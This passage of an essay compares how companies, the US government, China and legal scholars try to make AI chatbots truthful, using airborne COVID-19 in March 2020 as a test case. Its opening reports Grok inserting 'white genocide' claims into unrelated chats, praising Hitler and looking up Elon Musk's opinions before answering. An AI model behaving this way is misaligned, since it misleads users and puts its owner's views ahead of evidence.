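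xAI began publishing the system instructions for its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025. Somebody had changed them without authorisation, and Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published instructions told Grok to be extremely sceptical, to seek truth and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That July, xAI added a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it within days after Grok praised Hitler. Users then noticed that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI responded by telling it to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

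Scepticism towards authority would have helped Grok on this one question in March 2020. But it is no substitute for weighing evidence, and many people who distrusted the health authorities that month thought COVID-19 was no worse than flu. The episodes of 2025 are better evidence about control, because they showed that a few people at a company could change, almost overnight, what an AI told millions of users. Publishing the instructions at least let outsiders see some of the changes.

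### Rules that governments write

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order about the language models that US federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts, obtain documents about how each model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. A vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract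 and have to pay for the model's removal.

The order's wording about uncertainty would have supported a model that said "it may be airborne" in March 2020. But the CDC was then telling the public that the virus spread mainly through droplets, and an official at another agency would have needed some confidence to call a model truthful for contradicting the CDC. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Supporters see this as correcting a bias that developers had introduced, while critics see the government deciding a political dispute while demanding neutrality. The government both writes the standard and decides whether a model has met it, though only for models it pays for.

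China's rules apply to services for the general public. A draft of April 2023 would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The measures that took effect that August instead require effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable, which developers can achieve. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, undermining national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, so China already has something like certification, although truthfulness is only a small part of the assessment.

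Technical requirements from February 2024 tell developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of another set. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the model can't pass by avoiding politics. For sensitive uses such as medical information, the requirements list inaccurate content as a risk if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding, which makes consensus the test of accuracy in medicine.

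In March 2020, an AI that followed official Chinese guidance on how COVID-19 spreads would have given a better answer than one that followed WHO. China's National Health Commission had said in its February treatment guidelines that the virus might spread through airborne particles when people were exposed to high concentrations of them for a long time in a closed space. But in January, an AI that followed the Wuhan police would have called Li Wenliang's warning untrue. Deferring to an authority can produce a good or bad answer, and the AI can't tell which without examining the evidence itself.

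| Rules | What they mainly appeal to | Who judges | Likely answer on airborne COVID-19, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Evidence | Anthropic | It may well be airborne, though WHO denies it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Evidence and objectivity | OpenAI | Uncertain, perhaps with most weight on WHO's view |
| xAI's instructions of 2025 | Truth, with distrust of authority | xAI | WHO may be wrong, with no assurance of a balanced estimate |
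| US order of July 2025 | Truth and evidence | The agency buying the model | Uncertain, if officials accepted an answer that contradicted their own health agency |
| China's measures of 2023 | Authority, and consensus in medicine | State regulators | Possible in closed spaces, as official guidance stated |

### A legal duty to tell the truth

All these rules bind a developer through its own promises, a purchase contract or a state licence. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue for a general duty on the companies that provide language models. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain small errors, misleading references or biased information. A single such answer rarely does enough harm for anyone to sue, but Wachter and colleagues think the errors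 accumulate and will make shared knowledge less accurate and more uniform over time.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examines European human rights law and EU legislation on AI, online platforms and product liability, and finds only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors. In a case decided in 2021, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a painful skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A new product liability directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but still excludes information, so it is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot that gives the same advice.

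Wachter and colleagues base their proposal partly on the duties of institutions that people rely on for accurate information, including universities, schools, archives and libraries. They also draw on a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" when people typed a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions as Google's own content, although software had generated them from other people's searches. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once somebody reported an unlawful one. A duty triggered by complaints would work for defamation, where the victim has a reason to complain, but would do little about careless speech, which mostly goes unnoticed. Wachter and colleagues therefore want providers to reduce careless speech from the start.

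Their duty would be broader than the rule against negligent falsehoods. An answer could be careless even if every sentence in it was true, because it used unrepresentative sources or left out important uncertainty. The broader duty would protect users better, but it would be harder for courts to apply consistently.

In the United States, a general duty might also conflict with the constitution. In 2012 the Supreme Court sided with a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, and struck down the law against falsely claiming military honours. The leading opinion rejected the idea that the country needed "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", a reference to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Evans and colleagues think people may accept stricter rules for AI because such rules would leave human speech alone, but American courts have not settled how far the constitution protects what an AI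 says.

Wachter and colleagues argue that when a question has no single accepted answer, a model should represent the range of views and signal its uncertainty, and its provider should not choose one answer. They want decisions about what to align models with to come from open, democratic processes, not from companies alone. This avoids letting a single official body decide, but somebody still has to determine which views belong in the range and whether a question is open at all. In March 2020, experts disagreed about whether it was still an open question how COVID-19 spread. The public can reasonably vote on how a model should present such a disagreement, but a vote could not have settled how the virus spread.
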